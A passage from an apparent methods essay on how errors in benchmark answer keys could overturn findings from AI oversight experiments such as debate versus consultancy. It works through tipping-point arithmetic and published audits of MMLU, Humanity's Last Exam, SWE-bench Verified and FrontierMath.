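The row with repeat rates of 80% and 70% describes key errors that are unrelated to the overseers' performance. Each protocol then matches wrong key answers as often as right ones, so half the key would have to be wrong to cancel debate's lead. If overseers reach the truth on misleading questions more often with debate than with consultancy, debate has the lower key gain, and no amount of key error can cancel its lead.

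The general idea comes from econometrics. In *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, Masten and Poirier (2020) start with assumptions strong enough to give a definite answer, then gradually relax two of them. The frontier separates the combinations of relaxations that still support a conclusion from those that don't. One of their examples is the effect of having been a child soldier on later wages, where the two assumptions concern how people became soldiers and whether soldiering would change their rank in the wage distribution. They recommend publishing the frontier alongside the usual estimate.

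The frontier is a fairer response to the objection than dropping the worst case, because both sides have to state the difference they assume. A sceptic who suspects that protocol 1's assistant learned the key's mistakes in training might put the difference at about 1, which gives a tipping point of 10%. A defender who thinks the overseers were misled by much the same questions might put it at 0.2. The scores can't show which of them is right, so a researcher should publish the whole frontier, not just the point that suits the finding.

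In Li and colleagues' re-check of two AI judges, correcting 28 of 240 HaluEval labels moved the difference between the judges by eight items, so the measured difference in their key gains was 8/28, or about 0.29. At that value, a key error rate of about 35% would cancel a ten-point lead. About 3% was enough to cancel JEV's lead of 0.8 points, which the corrections reversed. One comparison between two models is weak evidence about debate or consultancy, but it shows that key errors can reverse a small lead even when they are far from the worst case.

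### Counting the questions

A researcher who has the individual verdicts can calculate the worst case more precisely by asking how much each question could reduce the lead.

1. On each question, subtract the share of protocol 2's overseers who matched the key from the share of protocol 1's overseers who did.
2. Repeat the subtraction with each of the other options treated as correct, and note the lowest result.
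3. Subtract the result of step 2 from that of step 1. This is how far the lead would fall if that question had the least favorable key.
4. Sort the questions from the largest fall to the smallest, and add up the falls until they equal or exceed the total lead.

The tipping point is the number of key errors needed to erase the lead, divided by the number of questions in the experiment. The count starts with the questions where correcting the key could reduce the lead most. In the invented experiment, these are the 40 questions that only protocol 1 matched, where each correction could reduce the lead by two. Next are up to 20 questions that neither protocol matched, where each correction could reduce it by one. The lead is 20, so ten corrections in the first group could erase it.

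Sorting gives the exact minimum because the lead is a sum with one term per question, so re-keying one question does not change what any other contributes. If a set of ten leaves out one of the ten questions that lower the lead most when re-keyed, swapping that question in for one with a smaller effect lowers the lead further. If the contributions depended on each other, the researcher might have to try every possible set of ten, and there are about 22 quadrillion of them for 200 questions.

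The number of key errors needed to erase a lead can be much higher than d/2 when several overseers judge each question. Suppose there are 100 two-option questions, with four overseers per protocol. On 40 questions, three overseers match the key with debate and one does with consultancy. On 20 the numbers are reversed, and on the other 40 the protocols do equally well. Debate leads by ten points. The protocols never differ by more than two of the four overseers on a question, so re-keying a question removes at most one question from the lead, and erasing it takes ten wrong key answers instead of five.

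### Dropping votes from a leaderboard

The closest work to this count in AI evaluation concerns rankings built from human votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looks for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked models. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare the answers of two anonymous models, removing 0.003% of the votes, or about three in every 100,000, was enough to change the top-ranked model.

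The site ranks models with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each one a score and bases the chance that one beats another on the difference between their scores. The scores are fitted jointly, so removing one vote can shift all of them and change the influence of the remaining votes. Sorting votes by influence is therefore no longer exact. Huang and colleagues estimate each vote's influence with a first-order approximation, remove the most influential votes and then fit the model again. If the ranking changes, they have shown that removing those votes is enough to change it. If it doesn't, the approximation may have missed a set of votes that would change it.

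Removing a vote or a question also shifts a comparison less than correcting a key answer can. In the invented experiment, a researcher would have to drop 20 of the questions that only protocol 1 matched to make the protocols tie, but correcting the key on ten of them would be enough. Both changes take a point from protocol 1, but correcting the key can also give a point to protocol 2.

A tiny tipping point mostly reflects how close the leading models are, so it doesn't mean that the votes are bad. The data can matter too. Huang and colleagues found rankings from MT-bench notably harder to change, and suggest that its expert annotators and carefully constructed prompts are the reason. They found no consistent difference between human votes and votes from language models.

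### Headline results from earlier experiments

The following table lists published scores and the tipping points calculated from them with simple arithmetic. Where the two sides of a comparison used different questions, the error rate applies to each set. A finding may lose statistical significance well before its lead reaches zero.

| Comparison | Scores | Lead in points | Worst-case tipping point |
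|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, assistant against none | 75.4% and 57.2% | 18.2 | 9.1% |
| Michael and colleagues, debate against consultancy | 84% and 74% | 10 | 5% |
| Khan and colleagues, human overseers, debate against consultancy | 88% and 78% | 10 | 5% |
| Khan and colleagues, model overseers, debate against consultancy | 76% and 54% | 22 | 11% |
| Carro and colleagues, after debate against before | 57.6% and 41.3% | 16.3 | 8.2% |
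| Carro and colleagues, same comparison on related statements | 58.4% and 50.6% | 7.9 | 3.9% |

Bowman and colleagues' participants also outscored the best version of the model working alone by 9.8 points. A key error rate of 4.9% could overturn that finding, about half the rate that could overturn their advantage over unassisted people. The comparison with the model is more interesting because oversight is supposed to improve on what the model can do alone.

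Khan and colleagues collected 953 verdicts from human overseers on only 47 questions, about 20 per question, so 5% of the key is just over two questions. More verdicts on the same questions would reduce random error but not the error from a wrong key. Two wrong key answers could remove at most 8.5 of the ten points, and three could remove all ten.

Three wrong key answers would cancel debate's lead only if every overseer matched the key on those questions with debate and none did with consultancy. That is unlikely, because consultants defended the keyed answer about half the time, and overseers did badly mainly when the consultant argued against it. If overseers always followed the consultant, about half would match the key on any question. The gap between debate and consultancy on each question would then be at most about half of the overseers, and cancelling the lead would take five wrong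 key answers, or nearly 11% of the questions.

For a precise count, a researcher would have to recalculate the lead after each change to the key, because the lead is not quite a plain sum. Khan and colleagues average the accuracy of overseers whose consultant defended the keyed answer with that of overseers whose consultant opposed it. Re-keying a question moves its consultancies from one group to the other, and the two groups were not the same size on every question.

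An answer entered the key only if every careful reader chose it, the question's writer had marked it as correct, and fewer than half of the readers given only 45 seconds with the story chose it. For the human experiments, the researchers also reviewed every question and its two answers. Requiring most hurried readers to miss the answer keeps easy questions out, but it may also favor misleading ones, where careful readers are more likely to share a mistake.

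Khan and colleagues' error analysis offers some further reassurance. They reviewed the transcripts, the overseers' explanations and the relevant parts of the stories for all 161 verdicts that disagreed with the key. Correcting a wrong key answer can reduce debate's lead only on a question where more overseers matched the key with debate than with consultancy. At least one consultancy verdict on any such question disagreed with the key, so the review covered it. The published list of causes has no category for a wrong key, but it attributes 14% of the mistaken debate verdicts and 4% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts to answers that required large inferences or guesses beyond the text. This is weak evidence, because the reviewers were explaining the overseers' mistakes and probably took the key as given.

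Debate also led in each of the six smaller experiments with human overseers that compared the two protocols before the main test. These used 16 or 32 questions each, with no repeats, which brings the total to 175 including the main test. If debate led by about ten points throughout, it would take at least nine wrong key answers to cancel the lead, so the tipping point is still about 5%. But those errors would have to favor debate repeatedly in separate sets of questions, which is less plausible than three errors happening to favor it in one set.

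The comparison with no help at all is more robust to key errors. People who saw only the question and the two answers scored 60%, 28 points below the debate score. They answered a separate, smaller set of 24 questions, so closing the gap would take at least seven wrong key answers, and seven would be enough only if all of them were in that set.

Michael and colleagues traced roughly four mistaken verdicts to bad questions, and counting all of them as correct would raise debate's lead by about one point. That correction leaves out bad questions on which overseers using debate matched the key, and those are the questions that could cancel the lead.

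### Before and after a debate

Carro and colleagues asked the same people for a verdict before and after they read a debate. The earlier verdict takes the place of protocol 2. Each of the 92 participants chose between two statements about a scientific or technological topic, so the published percentages convert directly into numbers of people.

| | People |
|---|---|
| Matched the key before the debate | 38 |
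| Moved to the keyed statement | 19 |
| Moved away from the keyed statement | 4 |
| Matched the key after the debate | 53 |

The gain is 15 verdicts, and only people who changed their minds affect it. If the key is wrong for someone who moved to the keyed statement, an apparent correction becomes a mistake, and the gain falls by two. Seven such errors would leave a gain of one verdict, and eight would turn it into a loss of one. Eight such errors in 92 verdicts, or 8.7%, would therefore overturn the finding. This is slightly above the 8.2% from the formula because the number of errors must be whole.

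If both statements in a pair are false, the participant was wrong before and after the debate, and the gain falls by only one. Cancelling the gain would take 15 such verdicts, or 16%.

Fewer than eight faulty statement pairs could be enough to overturn the finding, because two participants may have judged the same pair. The experiment used 100 pairs, ten for each of ten topics, and assigned participants to pairs at random within a topic. The published tables don't show how many participants judged each pair, but the data are public, so a researcher could run the count above on the pairs directly.

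The lead is larger than the one Khan and colleagues reported, but the key has had less scrutiny. Carro and colleagues took the true statements from specialist sources such as NASA, wrote the false ones to match, and acknowledge that no domain experts checked either set. No independent readers had to agree on the answer.

Errors in a key like this could also be grouped by topic, because all ten pairs on a topic rest on one general claim. For bioprinting, the claim marked as true is that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs. Whether this is true depends on what counts as an organ. Even so, reversing the key for a whole topic would probably not overturn the finding. About nine participants judged each topic, and at the average rate about two of them moved to the keyed statement and fewer than one moved away from it. Reversing the key for all nine verdicts would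 typically reduce the gain from 15 verdicts to about 12.

Most of the gain came from people who began with the wrong general belief about the topic. Among those 45 people, 13 moved to the keyed statement and two moved away, so six wrong keys would cancel the gain. Among the 47 who began with the right belief, six moved to it and two moved away, so two wrong keys would cancel the gain. The claim that debate corrects mistaken people is therefore much less sensitive to key errors than the claim that it also helps people whose general belief is already right.

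In a further test, 89 participants judged one pair of statements before the debate and a related pair afterwards. Matches with the key rose from 45 to 52. Here a wrong key answer affects only one of a person's two verdicts and changes the gain by one, so the tipping point is seven errors among 178 verdicts, or 3.9%. Carro and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that the benefit of debate transfers to related questions, although the score after the debate was not significantly above chance. The low tipping point is another reason to treat that interpretation as tentative, since nobody outside the team has checked the key.

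The gains were even more fragile for some model overseers. The accuracy of GPT-5.2, since superseded, rose from 84.9% to 90.4% when the researchers gave it no prior belief to adopt. It judged nearly every pair twice, once with the arguments in each order, so one wrong key answer could affect two verdicts. Wrong key answers for three pairs in 100 could therefore cancel the improvement.

### Effects that key errors could hide

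Key errors can also hide a real effect. If the observed difference is d, the true difference could be as large as δ once

e = (δ − d)/2.

If 5% of the answer key is wrong, two protocols with equal scores could differ by ten percentage points in true accuracy. A claim of "no effect" must therefore specify how large a difference would count as an effect before anyone can calculate how much key error would overturn it.

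In the consultancy test by Carro and colleagues, 41 of 80 participants matched the answer key before consultancy and 39 matched it afterwards, with 16 moving to the keyed statement and 18 moving away from it. If two of those 18, or 2.5% of the sample, had actually moved to the truth, consultancy would have helped slightly, and the claim that it brought no improvement would be false. For consultancy to have helped as much as debate did, eight of the 18, or 10% of the sample, must have moved to the truth. The data therefore give much better support to the claim that consultancy helped less than debate did.

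Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of a stronger model and a weaker overseer. Adding the critic helped in three pairs, by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points. In the other two, the differences were +1.4 and −0.2 points. They calculate that with about 950 coding problems they would probably have detected true effects of 3.3 and 4.6 points, and they claim only that there was no benefit larger than about three to five points. This margin accounts for sampling error, but errors in the key would widen it.

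The d/2 rule does not carry over to these results, because the points are macro-F1 and not accuracy. F1 for flawed solutions is

2 × flawed solutions rejected / (all solutions rejected + all flawed solutions).

F1 for correct solutions uses the same formula, with approvals in place of rejections. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two F1 scores, so the rarer class counts as much as the common one. Elasky and colleagues chose it because an overseer who approves nearly everything can score well on accuracy when most solutions are correct.

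An invented example shows how this affects the tipping point. Suppose the key marks 90 of 100 solutions as correct and ten as flawed. With debate, the overseer rejects seven of the flawed solutions and five of the correct ones. With consultancy, the overseer rejects four of those seven and two of the correct ones. Accuracy is 92% in both cases, but debate has the higher macro-F1. Now suppose the key is wrong about one or two of the three solutions marked as flawed that the overseer rejected only with debate.

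| Wrong key answers | Debate, macro-F1 | Consultancy, macro-F1 | Debate's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.796 | 0.728 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 0.761 | 0.748 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.722 | 0.770 | −4.7 |

Two wrong key answers in 100 are enough to overturn the finding, although the d/2 rule would put the tipping point at 3.4%, or four solutions. Each wrong answer removes more than five points because the key has only ten flawed solutions. The second removes more than the first, so sorting the questions once does not give the exact tipping point. But with one verdict per solution under each protocol, there are only eight kinds of solution, according to whether the key and each of the two overseers approve it. Solutions of the same kind are interchangeable, so a computer can find the exact tipping point by trying every combination of numbers from the eight kinds.

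When the two classes are about equally common, both in the key and in the verdicts, one wrong key answer changes macro-F1 by about as much as it changes accuracy. The stronger models in these experiments solved 61% to 74% of the problems by themselves, so the classes were moderately imbalanced. Half the difference is therefore a rough estimate of the tipping point, and probably a little too high. This estimate is about 7% or 8% for the three pairs in which debate helped. In the other two pairs, about 4% or 5% of key error could hide a ten-point benefit.

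These figures also depend on the overseer and its instructions. In one of the coding pairs, a simpler prompt for the overseer cut debate's lead from 14.0 to 7.3 points. A stronger overseer with the original prompt cut it to 3.3, and both changes together cut it to 1.9. Across these four versions, the rough tipping point falls from about 7% to about 1%. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the dependable figure for that pair, which suggests a tipping point nearer to 4%.

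The direction of the errors matters too. The key for the coding problems comes from test programs, which can miss a fault. If the critic points out a missed fault and the overseer rejects the solution, the experiment counts that correct verdict as a mistake. In the three pairs where debate helped, it mainly reduced how many flawed solutions overseers approved, so errors of this kind would hide that benefit.

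Some evidence suggests that errors in the key do not fully explain the two null results. Elasky and colleagues reviewed a sample of transcripts to see whether the overseers checked the solutions themselves. Among verdicts that matched the key, one of the two overseers, gpt-oss-20B, had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The other overseer's rate also fell. Errors in the key can affect which verdicts enter that sample, but not what the overseer wrote. The researchers also suggest that the critics in these pairs were no better than the overseers at telling correct solutions from flawed ones. That explanation is less secure because they scored critics and overseers against the same key.

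## Which key error rates to assume

Bounds that assume a maximum error rate are only as credible as that maximum. A critic can fairly object that researchers may choose whichever maximum preserves their finding. The best reply is to audit the key by re-checking some of its answers with a more reliable procedure. How much the audit reveals about the rest of the key depends on how the reviewers chose the answers to check.

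### Random and targeted audits

In a random audit, every key answer has the same chance of selection, so the share of errors in the sample estimates the share in the whole key. If reviewers draw 100 answers at random from a key of 1,000 and find six wrong, the best estimate for the key is 6%. In a targeted audit, reviewers check answers they already suspect, such as those that strong models dispute. A targeted audit finds more errors per hour, so it is better for repairing a key, but it gives only a lower bound on the error rate. If reviewers find six wrong answers among 100 suspicious ones, the key has at least six errors in 1,000, or 0.6%, and the other 900 answers could contain any number of errors.

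A random audit that finds no errors can still support an upper limit on the error rate. *VeRA* (2026), which uses programs to generate new variants of mathematics problems, reports an expert audit in which all 220 items passed. If a share L of such items were wrong, n independent draws would include no errors with probability (1 − L)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for L gives the usual 95% upper limit. For the 209 items that were generated variants, the limit is 1.4%. But variants that share an answer program can all be wrong together, so *VeRA* also counts each of the 149 families of variants once, which raises the limit to 2.0%.

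This limit does not apply to other kinds of items, even from the same source. When the experts audited harder versions of the problems, only 1,733 of 2,299 candidates passed at first, and another 454 passed after repair.

Random selection also doesn't help estimate a key's error rate if the reviewers assume the key is correct. In *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026), three reviewers checked whether an edit had changed the case as intended in 400 pairs of cases drawn at random from 6,913, and 389 pairs (97.25%) passed. The reviewers assumed that the original labels were correct, so the pass rate is no evidence about errors in those labels.

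### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each with tests that decide whether a model's code counts as a correct fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems (27.6% of the set). The auditors chose them because an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team re-checked every fault they reported. At least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had serious faults.

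Those 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full set of 500, so the error rate is at least 16.4%. Nobody audited 362 of the problems. If all of those were faulty too, the total would be 444, or 88.8%, assuming the engineers missed nothing in the problems they reviewed. OpenAI does not give this range, but it follows from the published counts.

The faults should be at least as common among the problems that o3 often failed as among the rest, because most were tests that reject correct solutions, which makes models fail. If so, at most 59.4% of the full set is faulty, which narrows the range considerably. Auditing a small random sample of the other 362 problems would narrow it further. If reviewers checked 50 of them and found two faulty, they would estimate about 14 faulty problems among the 362 and a fault rate of about 19% for the full set.

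The remainder may also contain errors, because a model can pass a faulty test if it saw the solution in training. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the problem description did not mention, and in its reasoning the model recalled it from the software's release notes.

The faults the auditors could classify were of two kinds. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. Both kinds mark correct work as wrong, so they can only lower the score of a model that writes code. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, and the faulty problems could account for up to 16.4 of the remaining 19.1 points.

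The way the problems were selected almost guaranteed that the errors would run in this direction. Tests that are too weak accept wrong solutions, so a problem with weak tests looks like one the model has solved. Few such problems would have been among the 138, so the audit provides little evidence about how common they are. The errors can also raise the score of an overseer who approves or rejects solutions, as well as lower it, because an overseer who makes the same error as the key is marked correct.

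### Why a list of likely errors is not a rate

Researchers can also search for key errors by comparing the answers of many models. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 questions in seven benchmarks. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In the version that Land and Bikel use, the probability that a model matches the key is

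floor + (ceiling − floor) × σ(slope × (ability − difficulty)),

where σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from zero to one. The floor allows for lucky guesses. The ceiling is the probability that an arbitrarily strong model would match the key.

Stronger models match the key more often when it is right and usually less often when it is wrong, because they tend to find the right answer. Land and Bikel first estimate the models' abilities from questions on which stronger models generally do better. They then fit each question twice, once with the ceiling fixed at one and once with it fixed at zero, and flag the question if the second fit explains the answers better. They flagged 874 of the 19,164 questions that remained after filtering.

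Among the 200 highest-ranked questions, 95% had a wrong answer in the key. That figure leaves out questions with no single best answer, and another model, GPT-5.4, decided which answers were wrong by weighing the judgements of several strong models. The 95% is the method's precision, the share of flagged questions that really are wrong. It doesn't measure how many wrong answers are outside the top 200, so a key with 1% errors and one with 20% errors could both produce a list of 200 questions with 95% precision.

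Estimating the overall error rate also requires a figure for the questions that the method did not flag, which Land and Bikel provide. About 81% of the flagged questions were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. That makes about 710 faulty questions among the flagged and about 550 among the 18,290 unflagged ones, or roughly 6.6% of all the questions. This rate is calculated from their rounded figures rather than reported in the paper, and it relies on GPT-5.4's labels. On these figures, the search appears to have missed more than two-fifths of the faulty questions, even though it was very precise at the top of the list.

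The method can also flag correct answers in the key. If weaker models guess and stronger models all choose the same plausible wrong option, the pattern looks exactly like a key error. Land and Bikel therefore treat flagged answers as candidates for review. The method also misses wrong keys that every model matches, since these produce no suspicious pattern.

### Published error rates

Few published audits directly cover answer keys from oversight experiments. The table below includes the source benchmarks of such experiments and some similar but harder question sets. The percentages are not directly comparable because the reviewers counted different faults and chose questions differently.

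| Key | What reviewers checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (Gema and colleagues, 2024) | 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject | Estimated 6.5% faulty |
| QuALITY (Michael and colleagues, 2023) | Mistaken verdicts only | Bad questions behind about 1.6% of verdicts, a rough floor |
| GPQA Diamond (Land and Bikel) | 165 questions, screened by comparing models' answers | 4% flagged, none adjudicated |
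| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry (FutureHouse, 2025) | 321 text-only questions | About 29% contradicted by published research |
| Humanity's Last Exam, all subjects (*HLE-Verified*, 2026) | All 2,500 questions | 45.7% revised, 27.6% uncertain |
| FrontierMath (Epoch AI, 2026) | The full set of 350 problems | 42% had errors |
| SWE-bench Verified (OpenAI) | 138 of 500 problems, chosen because o3 often failed them | At least 16.4% of the full set faulty |

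The MMLU estimate is the most useful for existing oversight experiments, although it dates from 2024. Bowman and colleagues used MMLU, and their participants' lead over unassisted people would remain even if 6.5% of the answer key were wrong and the errors fell where they would reduce that lead most. The participants' lead over the model working alone might not, because an error rate of 4.9% could eliminate it. Both statements assume that the study's sample of questions had about the same error rate as MMLU as a whole.

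The evidence for QuALITY is more limited. The figure from Michael and colleagues leaves out bad questions on which overseers matched the key. The debate experiments required annotators to be unanimous, but agreement is weaker evidence than an audit.

GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has a similar safeguard, as it includes only questions for which two independent experts both gave the keyed answer. How much this helps depends on whether the experts make independent mistakes. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key, and each expert gives the wrong keyed answer to 20% of those and the right answer to 70% of the correctly keyed questions. If the experts err independently, only about 0.4% of the surviving questions have a wrong key. If the second expert always shares the first one's mistake on a wrongly keyed question, about 2% do. Both rates are well below 5%,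 but the ceiling a researcher can defend is about five times higher in the second case.

### Audits of questions that models fail

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains 2,500 expert-written questions in over a hundred subjects. In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for research, checked its text-only biology and chemistry questions with human reviewers and an AI agent. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the exam's original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, adds that FutureHouse found support for about half of the answers and put around 20% in a "nuanced" category, where the verdict depends on interpretation. Counting all the nuanced answers as errors would raise the error rate from 30%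 to about 50%.

The newest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers the whole exam. It accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The revised share, 45.7%, includes questions where only the accompanying explanation was wrong, so it is not a key error rate. The models' scores give a rough estimate of how many questions had a change to the problem or the answer. GPT-5.2 gained 38.04 points on those questions and 9.95 points on the full text-only set. If its score on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up 9.95/38.04, or about 26%, of the set. The same calculation for the six other models in the comparison gives 24% to 29%. Counting every uncertain question as faulty too brings the total to a little over half.

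FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems maintained by the research institute Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records 135 corrections and 12 removals after human review, which together affected 42% of the original 350 problems. The rate was 43% in the three easier tiers and 38% in the hardest. The changelog doesn't separate wrong answers from faulty problem statements, so the share of wrong answers may be lower.

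Keys for very hard questions may contain more errors because experts find them harder to write and check. The way questions are selected probably adds to this. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) describes a filter that rejected any question leading models could answer. A model that correctly answers a wrongly keyed question is marked wrong, so the question passes the filter. The organizers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions stumped the models and went to human reviewers. If each attempt had been a separate question and every wrongly keyed question had passed the filter, a 3% share of wrong keys among the submissions would have become about 16% among the questions sent to reviewers. Ríos also attributes the high error rate to this way of choosing questions.

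An oversight experiment can create the same problem if the researchers keep only questions on which the overseer fails without help. Suppose the key is wrong on 5% of two-option questions, and the overseer alone is right on 80% of questions, whether or not the key is right. Out of 100 questions, the overseer disagrees with the key on 19 correctly keyed questions and 4 wrongly keyed ones. Keeping only those 23 raises the key error rate from 5% to 17%, so a researcher who filters questions this way cannot use the unfiltered benchmark's error rate.

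A 10% ceiling on the key's error rate seems defensible for an unfiltered sample from MMLU. For questions selected because strong models fail them, the audits of HLE and FrontierMath make any ceiling below about 40% hard to defend until someone has reviewed the key. With a ceiling that high, a ten-point difference between protocols would be uninformative without strong further assumptions.

### Errors concentrated in a few subjects

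A benchmark's overall error rate can be far too low or too high for a particular experiment. MMLU's virology questions, for example, were faulty far more often than its questions overall. If 40 of an experiment's 200 questions come from a subject with a 50% error rate and the other 160 come from subjects with a 5% rate, the expected number of wrong key answers is 28, or 14%.

Land and Bikel found similar contrasts within benchmarks. Their method flagged 32% of the questions in one chat category of RM-Bench, a test for models that judge responses, but at most 3% in its mathematics categories. In HLE, the kind of fault also varies by subject. Among the questions that Zhai and colleagues did not accept at the first stage, reviewers judged 37% of the mathematics answers and 38% of the biology and medicine answers invalid, while most answers in physics, engineering and the humanities were uncertain.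 A single error rate is therefore easier to defend for mathematics than for the humanities, where experts may never settle many of the answers.

Concentrated errors can also leave a finding intact. In the invented experiment, protocol 1 leads by 20 questions, and as few as ten wrong key answers could erase that lead. But suppose each question has only two options and all the errors are in one subject, where protocol 1 alone matched the key on eight questions. Corrections could reduce the lead only on those eight questions, by two each, so protocol 1 would stay ahead by at least four questions even if the whole subject were wrongly keyed. Researchers can use this argument only if they have good evidence that the key is correct in the other subjects.

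### Mistakes by the auditors

Reviewers make mistakes too. Before OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove those with faulty tests or descriptions. At least 82 of the 500 remaining problems were still faulty. The later audit was stricter, but its second team re-checked only problems in which an engineer had reported a fault. The re-check could therefore remove false alarms but not find faults the engineers had missed, so the 59.4% is a minimum even for the problems the engineers reviewed.

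False alarms matter most when few of the key's answers are wrong, because reviewers then have more right answers to reject by mistake. Suppose 2% of a key's answers are wrong, and reviewers miss a fifth of the errors and wrongly reject 3% of the right answers. They will report an error rate of about 4.5%, more than twice the true rate.

Planted control questions can measure the reviewers' error rates, and the correction formula from *Hard or Mislabeled?* then gives the key's true error rate. If the reviewers' error rates are uncertain, a researcher can apply the formula to every plausible combination of them, as Obradović does for reference tests whose accuracy is only approximately known. Suppose reviewers report errors in 5% of the key's answers, wrongly reject between 0% and 3% of right answers, and miss between 0% and 30% of wrong ones. The key's true error rate is then between 2.1% and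 7.1%, so the researcher should assume a ceiling of at least 7.1% rather than the reported 5%.

Competent reviewers can also disagree about what counts as an error. Scale AI, one of the organizers of HLE, responded to FutureHouse's 29% by reviewing a similar set of questions and found an error rate of 18%. Under a stricter criterion for agreement, the rate rose to 25%. A ceiling on the error rate for these questions would have to be at least 29%, unless the researcher can explain why FutureHouse's standard was too strict.

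Reviewers who see the keyed answer first may be inclined to accept it. In *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?*, reviewers judged each case independently before discussing disagreements and did not see the reference answer for the edited case. An audit of an answer key could use the same precautions, but a reviewer might still share the key author's misconception. Control questions would reveal this only if they included errors of the same kind.

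### Auditing part of the key

The surest way to justify a ceiling on the key's error rate is to re-check part of the experiment's own key. Suppose reviewers who make no mistakes re-check 50 of the 200 questions in the invented experiment. The overseer under protocol 1 matched the key on 40 of them. The reviewers find that five key answers are wrong and that the overseer was right on 38 questions. On the other 150, the overseer matched the key 120 times. If at most 10% of those 150 key answers are wrong, the overseer was right on 105 to 135 of them. Adding the 38 gives 143 to 173 correct answers out of 200, or 71.5% to 86.5%.

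This range is 15 points wide, compared with 20 without the audit. In general, re-checking a share q of the questions reduces the width from 2L to 2L(1 − q), as long as L still applies to the remaining questions and the range doesn't reach 0% or 100%. The reviewers can choose the questions any way they like, because a verified answer is certain no matter how its question was chosen.

A random sample also provides an estimate for the unaudited questions. The overseer matched the key on 40 of the 50 sampled questions but was right on 38, so key errors raised the score by 2/50, or four percentage points. Subtracting this from the 80% score on the full set gives an estimated accuracy of 76%. The estimate requires no ceiling or assumption about shared mistakes, because the audit measures the product e·g directly. However, it depends on only five wrong key answers, and another random sample could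 easily give a different result.

Reviewers can use their time better by sampling matches and disagreements at different rates. Suppose they check all 40 questions on which the overseer disagreed with the key, and a random 40 of the 160 on which they matched. They find that the key is wrong on eight of the disagreements, and that the overseer was right on five of those eight. They also find that the key is wrong on three of the 40 matches they checked. Each checked match represents four, so they estimate that the key is wrong on 12 of the 160 matches. The estimated accuracy is then (160 − 12 + 5)/200, or 76.5%, and the estimated key error rate is (8 + 12)/200, or 10%.

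If the reviewers had checked only the 40 disagreements, they would have had no estimate of the key's error rate among the matches. A 10% ceiling on the key's overall error rate would still allow up to 12 more wrong key answers among the matches, so the overseer would have been right on 153 to 165 questions, or 76.5% to 82.5%. A targeted audit can therefore greatly narrow the range of true accuracy, but only with a ceiling that comes from a source other than the audit.

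The random part of an audit should not be too small. In the re-check by Li and colleagues, 20 controls represented all 827 items on which both AI judges matched the label. If those controls were a simple random sample, a single error among them would have implied about 41 errors among the 827 items.

An audit also provides evidence about the key gain, which analysts otherwise have to assume. On the HLE questions whose problem or answer Zhai and colleagues changed, GPT-5.2 matched the original key 14.4% of the time and the revised key 52.5% of the time. If the original answers were all wrong, its key gain was about −0.38, and the other six models had gains between −0.30 and −0.40. These figures are rough because some revisions changed the wording of the problem, and the exam's filter had favored questions on which models disagreed with the key. Still, the gains differ by at most 0.1, compared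 with a difference of 2 in the worst case.

Other systems can differ much more. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, a model trained to score responses, agreed with the key on 78% of the detected mislabels, compared with 38% for other reward models. If every one of those questions had offered two options, the difference in key gain would have been 0.8. They suspect that this model was trained on overlapping data or tuned too closely to the benchmark, but they could not examine its training data.

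In a small experiment, reviewers can check every question. Re-checking all 47 questions in Khan and colleagues' main test, for example, would take little work compared with collecting the verdicts. The ceiling on the key's error rate would then have to cover only the reviewers' own mistakes.

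## Adding sampling error to the range

The ranges so far treat the observed score as exact. But the 200 questions in an experiment usually stand in for a larger pool of similar questions, and another 200 from that pool would have given a slightly different score. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies from sample to sample. For a score of 80% it is √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 2.8 points. Adding questions reduces this uncertainty but not the uncertainty from key errors.

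| Questions | 95% interval if the key is perfect | 95% interval if up to 10% of the key is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 74.5% to 85.5% | 65.3% to 94.7% |
| 2,000 | 78.2% to 81.8% | 68.5% to 91.5% |
| 20,000 | 79.4% to 80.6% | 69.5% to 90.5% |
| No limit | 80% | 70% to 90% |

Using a hundred times as many questions narrows the first interval from 11 points to about one, but the second only from 29 to 21. A researcher with a few hundred questions and a doubtful key will therefore usually learn more by auditing the key than by adding questions. Stoye (2021) faced a similar imbalance in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, which bounds the share of people infected early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when most people had not taken a test. He called statistical inference "a secondary concern".

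A claim about only the 200 questions has no sampling error from the choice of questions, so the original range of 70% to 90% applies.

### The true value or the whole range

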